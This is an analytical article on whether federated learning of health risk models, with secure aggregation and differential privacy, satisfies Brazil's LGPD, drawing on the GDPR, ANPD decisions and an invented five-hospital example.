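# Does privacy-preserving federated learning satisfy data protection law? Sensitive data under Brazil's LGPD

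## How federated learning works and what the LGPD regulates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that several organisations or many personal devices hold separately. A central coordinator sends the model to each holder. Each holder trains it on its own records, which stay where they are, and sends back only the resulting changes, called a model update. The coordinator then combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but risky to collect in a data centre.

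A model that estimates a person's risk of heart attack or stroke tends to improve when it is trained on more patients and more varied ones, but a single hospital's patients are often too few and too alike. Combining several hospitals' records in one database would help, but health records are among the data that privacy law protects most strictly. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) states that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, or LGPD) prohibit the centralisation of patient records. According to the paper, federated learning keeps hospitals compliant because the raw data never leave them.

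The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, is more guarded in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a briefing that Spain's regulator, the AEPD (2025), also makes available. According to the briefing, distributing the training exempts nobody from data protection law, and nobody should assume that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. Judging between these positions requires knowing fairly exactly what is transmitted during training and what the LGPD regulates.

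### One round of training

A risk model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in data such as a patient's age and blood pressure and produces a score. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the scores fit what happened to the patients in the records. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on the records just used.

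In *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction*, Mo, Smits and colleagues (2026) trained a federated model on data from two long-running Dutch health studies, Lifelines (148,230 eligible participants) and the Rotterdam Study (10,155). The model uses twelve predictors (sex, age, two blood pressure readings, three cholesterol values, two kidney measures, smoking, type 2 diabetes and hypertension) to estimate the ten-year risk of a first stroke, heart attack or heart failure. The network is small, with roughly 500 weights.

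1. The coordinator sent the same copy of the model to both sites. The common starting point matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks that had started from different random weights, the result was bad; when the two had started from the same weights, the average beat both of them.
2. Each site trained its copy on its own records, making 100 passes over them in batches of 1,024 people. That comes to about 11,600 small adjustments at Lifelines and 800 at Rotterdam, every round.
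3. Each site sent its new weights to the coordinator. Tertulino and colleagues have each hospital subtract the old weights from the new ones and send the difference. The choice hardly matters for privacy, because the coordinator knows which weights it sent out and can convert one form into the other.
4. The coordinator averaged what it received and so produced a new global model, the model that combines all participants' updates.
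5. The coordinator sent the global model back to the sites, and the next round began. Mo and colleagues ran twenty rounds.

The averaging in step 4 follows the formula that McMahan and colleagues call federated averaging:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_K w_K}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of participants, $n_k$ is the number of training records that participant $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total. Participant $k$'s weights after local training in the current round are $w_k$, and the new global model is $w_{\text{new}}$. Each participant's share of the average is proportional to its number of records. Lifelines trained on data from 118,584 people and Rotterdam on data from 8,124, so Lifelines accounted for about 94% of every average and Rotterdam for about 6%.

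Why weight by records, when every participant could have an equal vote? Suppose each participant takes a single step, using all its records at once. McMahan and colleagues show that averaging the results is then the same as

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{n_1 g_1 + n_2 g_2 + \dots + n_K g_K}{n}$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the model that the coordinator sent out, $g_k$ is the gradient on participant $k$'s records and $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is exactly the step that one computer would take if it held everybody's records. In other words, an update is a quantity calculated from patients' records, and in this simple case it is a piece of the very calculation that a centralised system would perform. Real systems let each participant take many steps before averaging, which breaks the exact equality but saves a great deal of communication. In McMahan and colleagues'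 experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The Dutch sites gained modestly from training a model together. Mo and colleagues measured performance with the C-statistic, which is roughly the chance that the model ranks a person who falls ill sooner above one who falls ill later or not at all (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). Compared with a model that each site trained alone, the C-statistic rose from 0.728 to 0.739 in Rotterdam and from 0.783 to 0.787 in Lifelines, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases.

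### Who takes part and how the data divide

The phones that McMahan and colleagues had in mind and the Dutch health studies are examples of two kinds of federation, cross-device and cross-silo. In cross-device federation the participants are phones, watches or other personal devices, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put their number at up to millions. In cross-silo federation they are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that devices drop out and have poor connections, while organisations hold large amounts of data and run solid computer systems. A hospital in a cross-silo federation has its own duties under data protection law, whereas the owner of a phone is usually the person the data describe, and somebody else has decided to train on that data.

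Federated learning also varies by how data are split among participants. In horizontal federated learning, participants hold the same attributes for different people, as when two hospitals record the same twelve measurements for different patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different attributes for the same people, as a hospital and a pharmacy chain might. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that data split by attribute need a very different training architecture. The averaging formula above assumes that every participant trains a complete copy of the same model, which a pharmacy without diagnoses cannot do. Participants in a vertical federation must also work out which people they have in common, which is itself a sensitive operation.

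Engineers often add one or both of two protections to the basic method. The first, secure aggregation, is a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. In the usual design, each participant masks its update with random numbers that cancel out when the coordinator adds the updates together.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a participant releases. A number called the privacy budget, or epsilon, determines this limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. In the version Tertulino and colleagues use, each hospital caps the size of every record's contribution to the gradient and adds random noise before sending anything.

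### What the LGPD covers

The LGPD is Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018. The Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house, publishes the text as *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), with later amendments, the most recent from February 2026. Under Article 3, the law applies to any person or organisation, public or private, wherever it has its headquarters and wherever the data are, if the processing takes place in Brazil, if it aims to offer goods or services to people in Brazil or to process their data, or if the data were collected in Brazil. A coordinator that handles personal data from Brazilian hospitals is therefore subject to the law even if it runs its server in another country.

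Article 4 lists the exceptions, such as private household use, journalism and national security. The exception for exclusively academic purposes matters for medical research. Such processing falls outside most of the law, but Articles 7 and 11, which list the permitted legal grounds, still apply, and Brazil's regulator holds that the law's general principles do too. A project that also serves to build a commercial product would have trouble qualifying as exclusively academic.

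Under Article 5, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Sensitive personal data are data on racial or ethnic origin, religious conviction, political opinion, membership of a trade union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, health, sex life, genetics or biometrics, when linked to a natural person. Every record in a cardiovascular data set is sensitive because the record as a whole concerns health, even if a column such as age would not be sensitive by itself. Article 11 extends the protection to any processing of personal data that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person. The LGPD does not cover anonymised data, which can no longer be linked to a person by reasonable means, but it does cover pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only with extra information kept separately.

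The LGPD defines processing (*tratamento*) as every operation carried out with personal data. Article 5 gives about twenty examples, which include transmission and transfer but also use, access and evaluation. A hospital does the last three when it trains a model on its own server, and the definition doesn't require data to leave the hospital. The engineering argument relies on the records never having moved, which shows that the hospital didn't transmit them but doesn't settle whether it processed them.

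The LGPD does not ban pooling patient records outright, although the wording of Tertulino and colleagues suggests that it does. Article 11 lists the cases in which an organisation may process sensitive data, such as when the patient gives specific consent or a research body is carrying out a study, and sharing records can in principle fit one of those cases. Two narrower prohibitions come close to an outright ban. Under Article 13, a research body that uses personal databases for public-health studies must process them only within the body itself and may never pass them to a third party. Article 11 also forbids controllers to share health data with one another for economic advantage, with exceptions for health services and related transactions. These limits give a hospital's lawyers good reason to be nervous about a shared database.

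The LGPD places responsibility on two kinds of party, which Article 5 calls controllers and operators. The controller makes the decisions about the processing. The operator, which the GDPR calls a "processor", processes data on the controller's behalf and, under Article 39, according to the controller's instructions. An organisation that in fact makes the decisions is a controller, even if a contract calls it an operator. In the Dutch project, no individual record left its site, but the institutions still signed a joint controller agreement and carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people concerned. Mo and colleagues present both as steps towards GDPR compliance.

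The Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) enforces the LGPD. A 2019 law created the authority, a constitutional amendment of February 2022 made the protection of personal data a fundamental right, and a law of October 2022 gave the authority its own legal personality, as its president told the Chamber of Deputies in a presentation (Ortunho Junior, 2025). According to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado* for 2025, a provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency, and Congress confirmed the change with Law 15.352 of 25 February 2026. Only the ANPD can impose the LGPD's administrative sanctions, and its interpretation of the law is final within the administration. Under Article 52 it can fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction. It can also order the deletion of data, suspend a database or prohibit the processing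 altogether.

### How the LGPD relates to the GDPR

Much of the legal writing on federated learning concerns the GDPR, which is close enough to the LGPD for that writing to be useful in Brazil. The European Commission compared the two laws point by point before it allowed personal data to flow freely from the EU to Brazil. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), dated 26 January, found that both laws define processing as "any operation" on personal data, protect the same categories of sensitive data, and have similar rules on controllers and processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, had reviewed the draft in *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025). *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the Board stressed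 how closely the Brazilian framework follows the GDPR, and that Brazil adopted a matching decision for the EU on 27 January.

European guidance is not binding in Brazil, where the ANPD and the courts interpret the LGPD. The LGPD also differs from the GDPR in places. According to the European Commission, Article 7 of the LGPD adds four legal grounds to the six in the GDPR, including studies by research bodies and the protection of health in procedures that health professionals carry out. European conclusions about what counts as personal data therefore apply to Brazil more easily than conclusions about which legal ground allows a hospital to use that data.

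### Five hospitals and one company

In an invented example, a public hospital, a university hospital and three private hospitals in Brazil want to train a cardiovascular risk model over twenty rounds, using the same twelve predictors as the Dutch model. A for-profit company coordinates the training. It runs the server, sends out the model, combines the updates and hopes to sell the result to clinics. The federation is cross-silo, with the data split by person. The table gives each hospital's number of records and the value of one of the model's roughly 500 weights after local training there.

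| Participant | Patient records | Share of the average | One weight after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | 40,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| University hospital | 25,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Private hospital A | 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Private hospital B | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Private hospital C | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The company multiplies each hospital's weight by that hospital's share and adds the products: 0.120 + 0.065 + 0.040 + 0.024 + 0.020 = 0.269. It does the same for every other weight, which completes the round. Hospital C's unusual value of 0.40 has little effect on the result.

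The LGPD treats the six parties differently. It reserves the term "research body" for public entities and Brazilian non-profits that have research in their mission or stated purpose, so the university hospital may well qualify, but the company cannot. Article 52 does not let the ANPD fine public bodies. The public hospital therefore risks a warning or a suspended database, while the company and the private hospitals also risk a fine.

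In federated learning, personal data may be present in the records each participant trains on, the updates exchanged during training, and the resulting models. The AEPD briefing separates these in much the same way.

Each of the 100,000 local records describes a patient's health and is clearly personal data, even if the hospital replaces the name with a code. The Rotterdam site, too, kept its pseudonymised data in a secure workspace. The briefing treats local training on such records as processing that needs a valid legal basis, transparency towards patients, data minimisation and security.

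Over twenty rounds the five hospitals send the company a hundred updates. Each update consists of about 500 numbers, with no names or rows of patient data. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the records behind it and will generally contain much less. They also show that if a model has a separate input for each word, the non-zero entries in a gradient reveal exactly which words a phone's owner typed. A hospital model could behave similarly if one of its inputs were 1 for patients with a rare diagnosis and 0 for everyone else, because the corresponding entries would stay at zero unless a patient in the batch had the disease. Common conditions such as hypertension would reveal far less. With only two participants, as in the Dutch federation, a site that knows both record counts can also subtract its own share from the average and obtain the other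 site's weights. The briefing advises controllers to assess, case by case and before the system starts, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange. It says reconstruction is likely to be difficult and to succeed for only a fraction of the training data.

The global model is the hardest to contain because the company holds every version, all five hospitals receive a copy after each round, and the finished model goes to clinics that had no part in the training. Models can retain details of individual training records, and the briefing again recommends assessing case by case whether a model counts as personal data. A hospital can delete its own records when the project ends, but its patients' data will already have influenced the weights in every copy the company has sold.

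## Four views on whether federated learning satisfies the law

Lawyers for the five hospitals would find four different answers to whether their project complies with the LGPD. Many engineers think it does because patient records never leave the hospital. Some people think secure aggregation and differential privacy make the updates anonymous, which puts them outside the law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, among others, holds that data protection law applies at every stage and regards federated learning as one safeguard. Others think the dispute over anonymity misses the point, because a model can harm people even if nobody could identify them from it.

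### The records stay in the hospital

The engineering argument starts from the shortage of patients at any one hospital, which is worse for rare diseases and worst for rare diseases in children. According to *A Privacy-Preserving Ecosystem for Developing Machine Learning Algorithms Using Patient Data* (2025), federated learning keeps patient records inside the hospital and complies with data protection regulations because nobody discloses raw data. *Federated Data Analytics for Cancer Immunotherapy* (2025) makes the same claim about the GDPR and HIPAA, the United States health information law. Tertulino and colleagues, at a federal institute in north-eastern Brazil, extend the claim to the LGPD.

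There are good reasons for this view. If the five hospitals copied their records into one database, a single breach could expose all 100,000 patients, and no hospital could be sure what happened to its copy afterwards. Federated learning removes the need for that database, and the company in the example would never see a patient's record. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in the briefing that the AEPD also publishes, accepts that one breach is then very unlikely to reach all the training data, and that hospitals may be better able to stop anyone reusing records for an unlawful purpose. Both points matter under the LGPD, because Article 6 requires organisations to protect personal data from unauthorised access and to take measures that prevent harm.

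Engineers often also claim that the law leaves hospitals no alternative to federated learning. Tertulino and colleagues describe pooling data as prohibited, and later in the same paper call it legally infeasible under both the GDPR and the LGPD. For the LGPD, they cite an article by Nascimento and Silva (2023) about universities' online publication archives, rather than the statute itself.

The statute, in the compiled text published by the Presidency of the Republic, contains no such general ban. Article 5 defines "shared use of data" to include communication, transfer and interconnection of personal data between public bodies, between public and private ones, or among private ones. Under Article 7, a controller that relied on a person's consent must obtain specific consent before passing the data to other controllers. Legislators who meant to forbid sharing would have had no reason to set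 conditions on it. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) more accurately describes cross-border sharing as "strictly constrained".

Even so, the claim has some truth, because Article 11 has a rule against sharing health data for economic advantage. The exceptions cover health services, pharmaceutical assistance and health care (Câmara dos Deputados, 2019). The company in the example wants to sell its model, so the hospitals might well break this rule if they copied their records into its database, unless a risk model for clinics fitted one of the exceptions. Tertulino and colleagues are wrong about the LGPD in general, but a lawyer might give these hospitals much the same advice.

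It is less clear that keeping the records in place avoids the same rule. The ban covers shared use as well as communication, and shared use includes the shared processing of databases. Article 5 defines a database as a structured set of personal data in one place or several. Under a literal reading, five hospitals that train one model on records in the same format come close to processing a shared database in five places. A court might reject that reading, since each hospital opens only its own records. *A Privacy-Preserving Ecosystem for Developing Machine Learning Algorithms Using Patient Data* mentions the extra revenue that hospitals could earn by letting outsiders compute on data without seeing it, and a Brazilian hospital with the same plan would need to know whether the ban applies.

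The larger gap in the argument is that it covers only disclosure, one of many forms of processing. Some engineers also claim less. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) states that federated learning reduces the risk of centralising data but does not guarantee privacy by itself.

### What leaves the hospital is anonymous

One can argue that the LGPD governs training inside each hospital but not what the company receives. If the hospitals used both secure aggregation and differential privacy, the company would receive only a noisy sum of the five updates. The LGPD defines anonymised data by reference to the reasonable technical means available at the time of processing, so an update need not withstand every conceivable attack to count as anonymised. If the protected sum meets that standard, the company receives no personal data, and the rules on storing, sharing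 or exporting personal data don't apply to what is on its server.

Recent European case law gives this argument some support. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, discusses a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every context. Their status depends partly on whether the party handling them has access to the extra information needed to identify someone. The hospitals have that information and the company doesn't.

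The closest scholarly support comes from *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues, 2023), a review of the literature on federated learning and the GDPR by a team that includes lawyers and computational biologists. In January and February 2022, the team searched legal and scientific databases for open-access work in English or German from 2016 onwards, and kept 56 of the 6,498 publications they found. Two reviewers extracted the findings independently and sorted them into four topics: the status of the models, the parties' roles, control of the data, and the effect of added protections.

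Several limits weaken the review as evidence. Only six of the 56 publications connected the law directly with the technology, while the other 50 dealt with one or the other. The reviewers did not grade the quality of what they included, so a law firm's blog post counts alongside journal articles. They also found no court decisions on the subject.

The publications disagreed on whether a hospital's update (a "local model" in the review) is personal data. In a 2019 post on the blog of the law firm CMS, Kaulartz reasoned that updates are typically anonymous even without added protections, because an update goes through several processing steps before it leaves the hospital and each step is suited to removing the link to a person. A 2020 guide by Aichroth and colleagues for Bitkom, the German digital industry association, likewise presents the view that the GDPR places no restrictions on updates.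 Rossello and colleagues (2021) answered that an update can be personal data unless the participants protect it, because it retains features of the records behind it. Brauneck and colleagues agreed with Rossello and would treat updates as personal data unless they are protected by differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, the family of cryptographic methods that includes secure aggregation.

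They are less consistent about the global model, calling it "likely" personal data in the abstract but its status uncertain in the discussion. Three of the publications they reviewed considered it anonymous.

Brauneck and colleagues conclude that federated learning combined with both protections offers enough security to satisfy the GDPR. This means that a hospital using them can meet the GDPR's security requirements, not that the updates fall outside the law. One work in the review, a 2020 legal handbook on artificial intelligence, includes the further argument that each added protection makes extraction harder, until the global model and its aggregation qualify as anonymous and the GDPR no longer covers them. Brauneck and colleagues report this argument without adopting it, and note continuing controversy over whether the protections are sufficient to anonymise an update.

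Some of the reviewed authors doubted that the protections would work as intended. If the coordinator adds the noise, the hospitals have to trust it to do so, and the noise does not protect them from a dishonest coordinator. Noise also makes the model less accurate. Brauneck and colleagues found a source that credited differential privacy with solving the transparency problem, which it cannot do.

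The argument lacks an agreed threshold. Tertulino and colleagues suggest that a privacy budget between 2 and 4 should satisfy regulators, but they cite no rule that sets such a figure. Anyone arguing that the protected updates fall outside the LGPD would have to show that a particular combination of noise, number of hospitals and model size prevents identification by any reasonable means, not just that the project uses both protections.

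### The law applies throughout

In *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, Truong, Sun and colleagues (2020) gave an early version of the position that regulators now take. They surveyed the technical protections and assessed them against the GDPR's requirements. They concluded that federated learning does not naturally comply, even though the service provider never acquires anyone's data, because attackers can extract personal information from the parameters that participants send. They treat these local model parameters as the personal data in a federated system, whereas in an ordinary system the personal data would be the original records.

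They then went through the GDPR's principles one at a time. Federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy did well on storage limitation, for instance, because the server does not need to keep individual updates. It did badly on fairness and transparency. Nobody can easily explain how a complex model reaches its results, and a coordinator that cannot inspect the records or the individual updates will struggle to check them for bias.

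Truong and colleagues' most awkward finding concerns purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose it has stated. A malicious participant can send updates that secretly train the model to do something else as well. They cite an experiment in which an attacker needed to control fewer than 1% of participants to do this. To detect the attack, the coordinator would have to look at individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. A hospital that adopts secure aggregation to satisfy another principle therefore makes it harder to show that it complies with purpose limitation.

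Parts of this analysis are outdated, and parts never suited hospitals. Truong and colleagues treated the global model as completely anonymous and concluded that people in a federated system do not need the rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction, portability or objection. Their typical participant was a phone user, who can agree to terms and conditions before joining. In the example, the hospital joins, and the patient may never hear of it.

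The European Data Protection Supervisor makes no such assumption about the global model. Its June 2025 briefing (AEPD copy) calls for case-by-case assessment. The Supervisor thinks federated learning can count as a privacy-enhancing technology if developers apply it correctly, and that it can improve the result of a data protection impact assessment when an organisation processes sensitive data on a large scale. The organisation must still carry out the assessment, and people should be told of the risk that someone could reconstruct their data.

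The Supervisor also lists problems that a central database would not have. No one can compare the hospitals' records to catch errors, and it may be hard to judge how credible each source is. Every hospital's server becomes a possible point of attack, so the system is only as secure as its weakest server.

The strictest proposal comes from Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company or hospital can test an AI system before it goes on the market, and every EU member state must have at least one by 2 August 2027. Flores Ceballos and colleagues propose that if the records at any hospital in a sandbox are not anonymous, the participants should treat the updates as personal data, even when tests indicate only a low risk. In their example,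 several hospitals training a model to predict when patients will deteriorate would settle who is responsible for sending, storing, combining and accessing the updates before anyone deploys the model.

Flores Ceballos and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that attacks keep improving, so the risk of identification "can rarely be considered entirely absent". This overstates existing law, because neither the GDPR nor the LGPD requires the risk to be absent. Both use a test of reasonable means. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models, which they quote, lists the documents a developer should keep, including measurements of how likely re-identification is. Those measurements would have little purpose if the law required the likelihood to be zero. They present the rule as a precaution, though, and it is useful as one because the hospital's lawyer can apply it on the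 first day, without waiting for a specialist to attack the model.

Under this approach, a hospital that accepts a less accurate model in return for strong noise has the same legal status as one that sends its updates unprotected. Someone who favours the anonymity argument might object that this punishes good engineering. The outcomes could still differ, because the LGPD's accountability principle requires an organisation to show that its measures are effective, and a hospital with strong protections has more evidence to offer. It would also be in a better position if something went wrong.

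The argument that the law applies throughout is strongest for the local records, where it needs only the definition of processing. It is less useful as guidance on the updates. Judging them case by case may be correct, but it leaves five hospitals to work out separately how the law classifies the same five hundred numbers.

### Anonymity is the wrong test

Suppose that Hospital C, the smallest of the five, is the only one in a region where people develop heart disease for somewhat different reasons. Its unusual weight of 0.40 barely affected the average, so the finished model may estimate risk badly for people like its patients. With secure aggregation, the company could not see that one hospital's update was unusual. When clinics in that region used the model, it would harm people there even though nobody could identify a patient from it.

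Jacquemin, a researcher at Maastricht University, argues that a focus on privacy leaves out harms of this kind. European data protection law centres on the individual and on whether someone can identify them. But the damage often comes from the patterns and predictions that an organisation infers from large amounts of data. An insurer can use such a pattern to set premiums without knowing whose records produced it. Jacquemin points to medical AI systems that consistently gave patients of colour lower priority than white patients, and to statistical findings in genomics that harmed minority groups.

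Jacquemin also criticises the label "privacy-enhancing technology". Privacy looks like the most concrete and solvable of the ethical problems with health data, so people focus on it. An organisation can then use its privacy technology to make a project look legitimate, while nobody asks whether the research question was good or whether minority groups had any part in it. Jacquemin sees the same risk in policy. The EU is testing a federated model for its European Health Data Space, a scheme for exchanging health data across borders, and this adds to the technique's reputation as a safe choice.

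Jacquemin concedes that keeping individual records local gives some more security than a central database, but objects to treating that gain as enough to make a project acceptable. Jacquemin would add ethics committees to approve and monitor projects, independent audits, and an assessment of how a model's results affect vulnerable groups.

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue that federated learning adds its own opacity, which they call "federation opacity", and that this creates a "double black box" problem in medicine. Tertulino and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues (2024) in which careless use of differential privacy amplified demographic biases already present in individual hospitals' data. If that holds generally, making patients harder to identify can make the model worse for their demographic group.

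Jacquemin's paper makes an ethical argument and contains no experiment. Its examples of discrimination come from medical AI and genomics in general, so they show that anonymous data can lead to harm, but not that federated models do more harm than others. A hospital that trained on a central database could produce the same biased model, although its engineers would be more likely to notice the bias.

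The main reply is that legislators did not design data protection law to cover every harm a model can cause. A clinic's faulty risk score might be a matter for medical device rules, consumer law or anti-discrimination law. On this view, if "personal data" covered every harmful statistic, the term would have no useful limits. Jacquemin provides some support by noting that the EU's AI Act has separate duties on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Flores Ceballos and colleagues point out that the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and take measures against it.

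The reply works only where the other law applies. According to Flores Ceballos and colleagues, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others, such as those built into medical devices. The bias check is also harder when no one can see all the records.

Article 6 of the LGPD includes a principle of non-discrimination, which forbids processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. This would cover a company that set out to exclude a group. It fits Hospital C less well, because the principle refers to purposes and nobody there intended to discriminate. Still, each time a clinic enters a new patient's blood pressure into the finished model, it processes that patient's health data, and the LGPD applies to that act even if the model contains no personal data. The law therefore addresses some of the harm to individual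 patients when the model is used, but it offers much less to a region or an ethnic group as such.

Jacquemin's argument is therefore compatible with the Supervisor's. It bears on the narrower question of compliance mainly as a warning that a project could comply with the LGPD at every stage and still deserve an ethics committee's refusal.

### Where the views part

The engineers' argument differs from the others on whether training on records that never move needs its own legal ground. The answer depends on how the ANPD and the courts apply the definition of processing in Article 5, so no experiment can settle it.

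The dispute over anonymity raises the legal questions of how much risk may remain and whether to judge it from the company's position or that of anyone who might obtain the updates. It also raises the factual question of what an attacker could recover from the hundred updates or the model on sale. The case for anonymity would fail for that system if attackers recovered patients' blood pressure readings. The hospitals would still have to justify the training even if attackers recovered nothing.

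Secure aggregation and differential privacy might change the legal status of what the hospitals send, or they might only lower the risk in a system that the law still governs. The hospitals want to know which, because adding noise makes the model less accurate. Views also differ on the necessity principle. The Supervisor points out that federated learning reduces what a hospital sends to others but does not affect how much data it uses for training.

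The sources also disagree about who is responsible for the project. Truong and colleagues treat the coordinator as both controller and processor. Jacquemin would look at who decides the purposes and means of the processing, so the hospitals and the company could be jointly responsible. A patient who objected could then have a claim against the company, although it never held the patient's record.

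## Whether training on local records needs its own legal ground

If the five hospitals copied the Dutch schedule of a hundred passes per round for twenty rounds, each hospital's computer would read each of its patients' records 2,000 times. The LGPD counts that reading and calculating as processing, and Article 11 permits the processing of sensitive data only in the cases it lists, none of which depends on where the data are stored. A hospital therefore needs a legal ground for training even if the records never leave its server.

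A hospital already has a legal ground for keeping its records because it treats the patients. The ANPD's fullest answer on whether that ground might also cover training comes from a case about schools. The education department of Paraná, a state in southern Brazil, took attendance by facial recognition. Teachers photographed their classes, and software matched the faces against three stored photographs of each pupil. The department's figures for 2021 show that the scheme covered 2,136 schools and about a million pupils.

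In a technical note on the case, the ANPD (2026) held that a controller must choose a single legal ground for each purpose before it starts processing. The department had cited several grounds for taking attendance. It had also defended the system as a way to spot intruders and risky behaviour, which the ANPD treated as an entirely different purpose that parents had never heard about. Diagnosing a patient and building a risk model for sale differ at least as much as those two purposes.

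Under the ANPD's rule of one ground per purpose, training on patient records needs a ground in Article 11 even if it is compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. The LGPD does allow further use of data for a compatible purpose. The ANPD's research guide, *Processing of personal data for academic purposes and for carrying out studies* (Maciel, Costa and colleagues, 2023), presumes that research is a compatible use, especially when a research body does it. A hospital must still weigh how sensitive the data are, what patients would expect, the safeguards and the ethical standards for research. Keeping the records in place counts in the hospital's favour on safeguards, but it doesn't change what the model is for.

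### Legitimate interest and the Meta case

Article 7 lists ten grounds for processing ordinary personal data. One is legitimate interest, which lets a controller process data without consent, provided that its interest does not override people's rights and reasonable expectations. A company that wants to train a model on data from millions of people would naturally choose this ground. Article 11's eight grounds for processing sensitive data do not include legitimate interest.

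The ANPD applied this to model training in 2024. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June it could train generative AI on Facebook and Instagram users' publicly available posts, images, audio and video, relying on legitimate interest. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop. According to *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD reasoned that such material can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality, so it may be sensitive.

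The ANPD also had an objection that would have applied to non-sensitive data. People had posted to keep in touch with family and friends, often long before the policy changed, and could not have expected Meta to train a model on their posts. Brazilian users had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), a statement by the research group Data Privacy Brasil welcoming the order, quotes the vote of Miriam Wimmer, the director in charge of the case. Wimmer found strong indications that legitimate interest did not support the training, whether because of the sensitive data or because of users' expectations.

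The ANPD upheld the order on 10 July because Meta had offered safeguards without saying when it would introduce them. It lifted the suspension on 30 August for everyone except people under 18. By then Meta had agreed to notify users at least 30 days ahead, make the opt-out form quicker to reach, pseudonymise data before training and guard against re-identification. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that notices began to go out on 3 September. The ANPD left it to the full inspection to decide whether legitimate interest can ever support AI training.

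The regulator let Meta resume training on the basis of safeguards, although the posts presumably still contained sensitive data. That might reassure a hospital's lawyer, but the decision was provisional, and the sensitive details in Meta's data were mixed in with ordinary content such as holiday photographs. A cardiology data set consists entirely of health data, which the hospital selected for that reason. If legitimate interest was doubtful for Meta, it is hard to see how it could help Hospital C.

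### The grounds that remain

Any hospital can rely on specific consent. Article 11 requires the patient's consent to be specific, to stand out from the rest of the document, and to relate to specific purposes. Article 8 makes general authorisations void, so a line in the admission form about "research and improvement" would not be enough. A hospital also cannot collect consent signatures as a precaution while relying on another legal ground. When Paraná's education department had parents sign a consent form while claiming grounds that need no consent, the ANPD found that the department had knowingly given them wrong information.

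Getting consent on this scale would also be laborious, because the five hospitals would have to reach up to 100,000 people, some of whom last visited years ago. The patients who reply may differ from those who don't, so a model trained only on the records of patients who consent could be less accurate for everyone else.

The other seven grounds apply without consent, but only where the processing is indispensable for the stated aim. The ANPD applied this requirement strictly in Paraná. The department's own rules let teachers take attendance by hand when the internet failed, which indicated that the cameras were not needed, and the ANPD concluded that convenience was not enough. A hospital would similarly have to consider whether it could build the model without these records, for instance from data that are already anonymous. To show that it could not, it would need evidence, such as a comparison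 in which a model trained on anonymous data predicts much worse.

Four of the seven grounds are easy to rule out. The ground for legal obligations doesn't fit because no law obliges a hospital to train a risk model. Nor do the grounds for exercising legal rights and for preventing fraud in identity checks. The ground for protecting someone's life or physical safety would fit only if it were stretched to cover any research that might one day save a life.

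That leaves health care, public policy and research. The health-care ground covers the protection of health, "exclusively" in procedures that health professionals, health services or health authorities carry out. It clearly covers a cardiologist who enters a patient's blood pressure into a finished model, but it is less clear whether it covers training the model. A hospital is a health service, and better prediction protects health, which supports including training. However, training is not a procedure on anybody, since the patient whose record is used gets no diagnosis from it and may never come back. If the ground did extend to training, any clinic could develop products from its records without consent, and Congress's restriction of the research ground to certain bodies would mean little in the health sector. The narrower reading seems better, though the ANPD has yet to settle the question.

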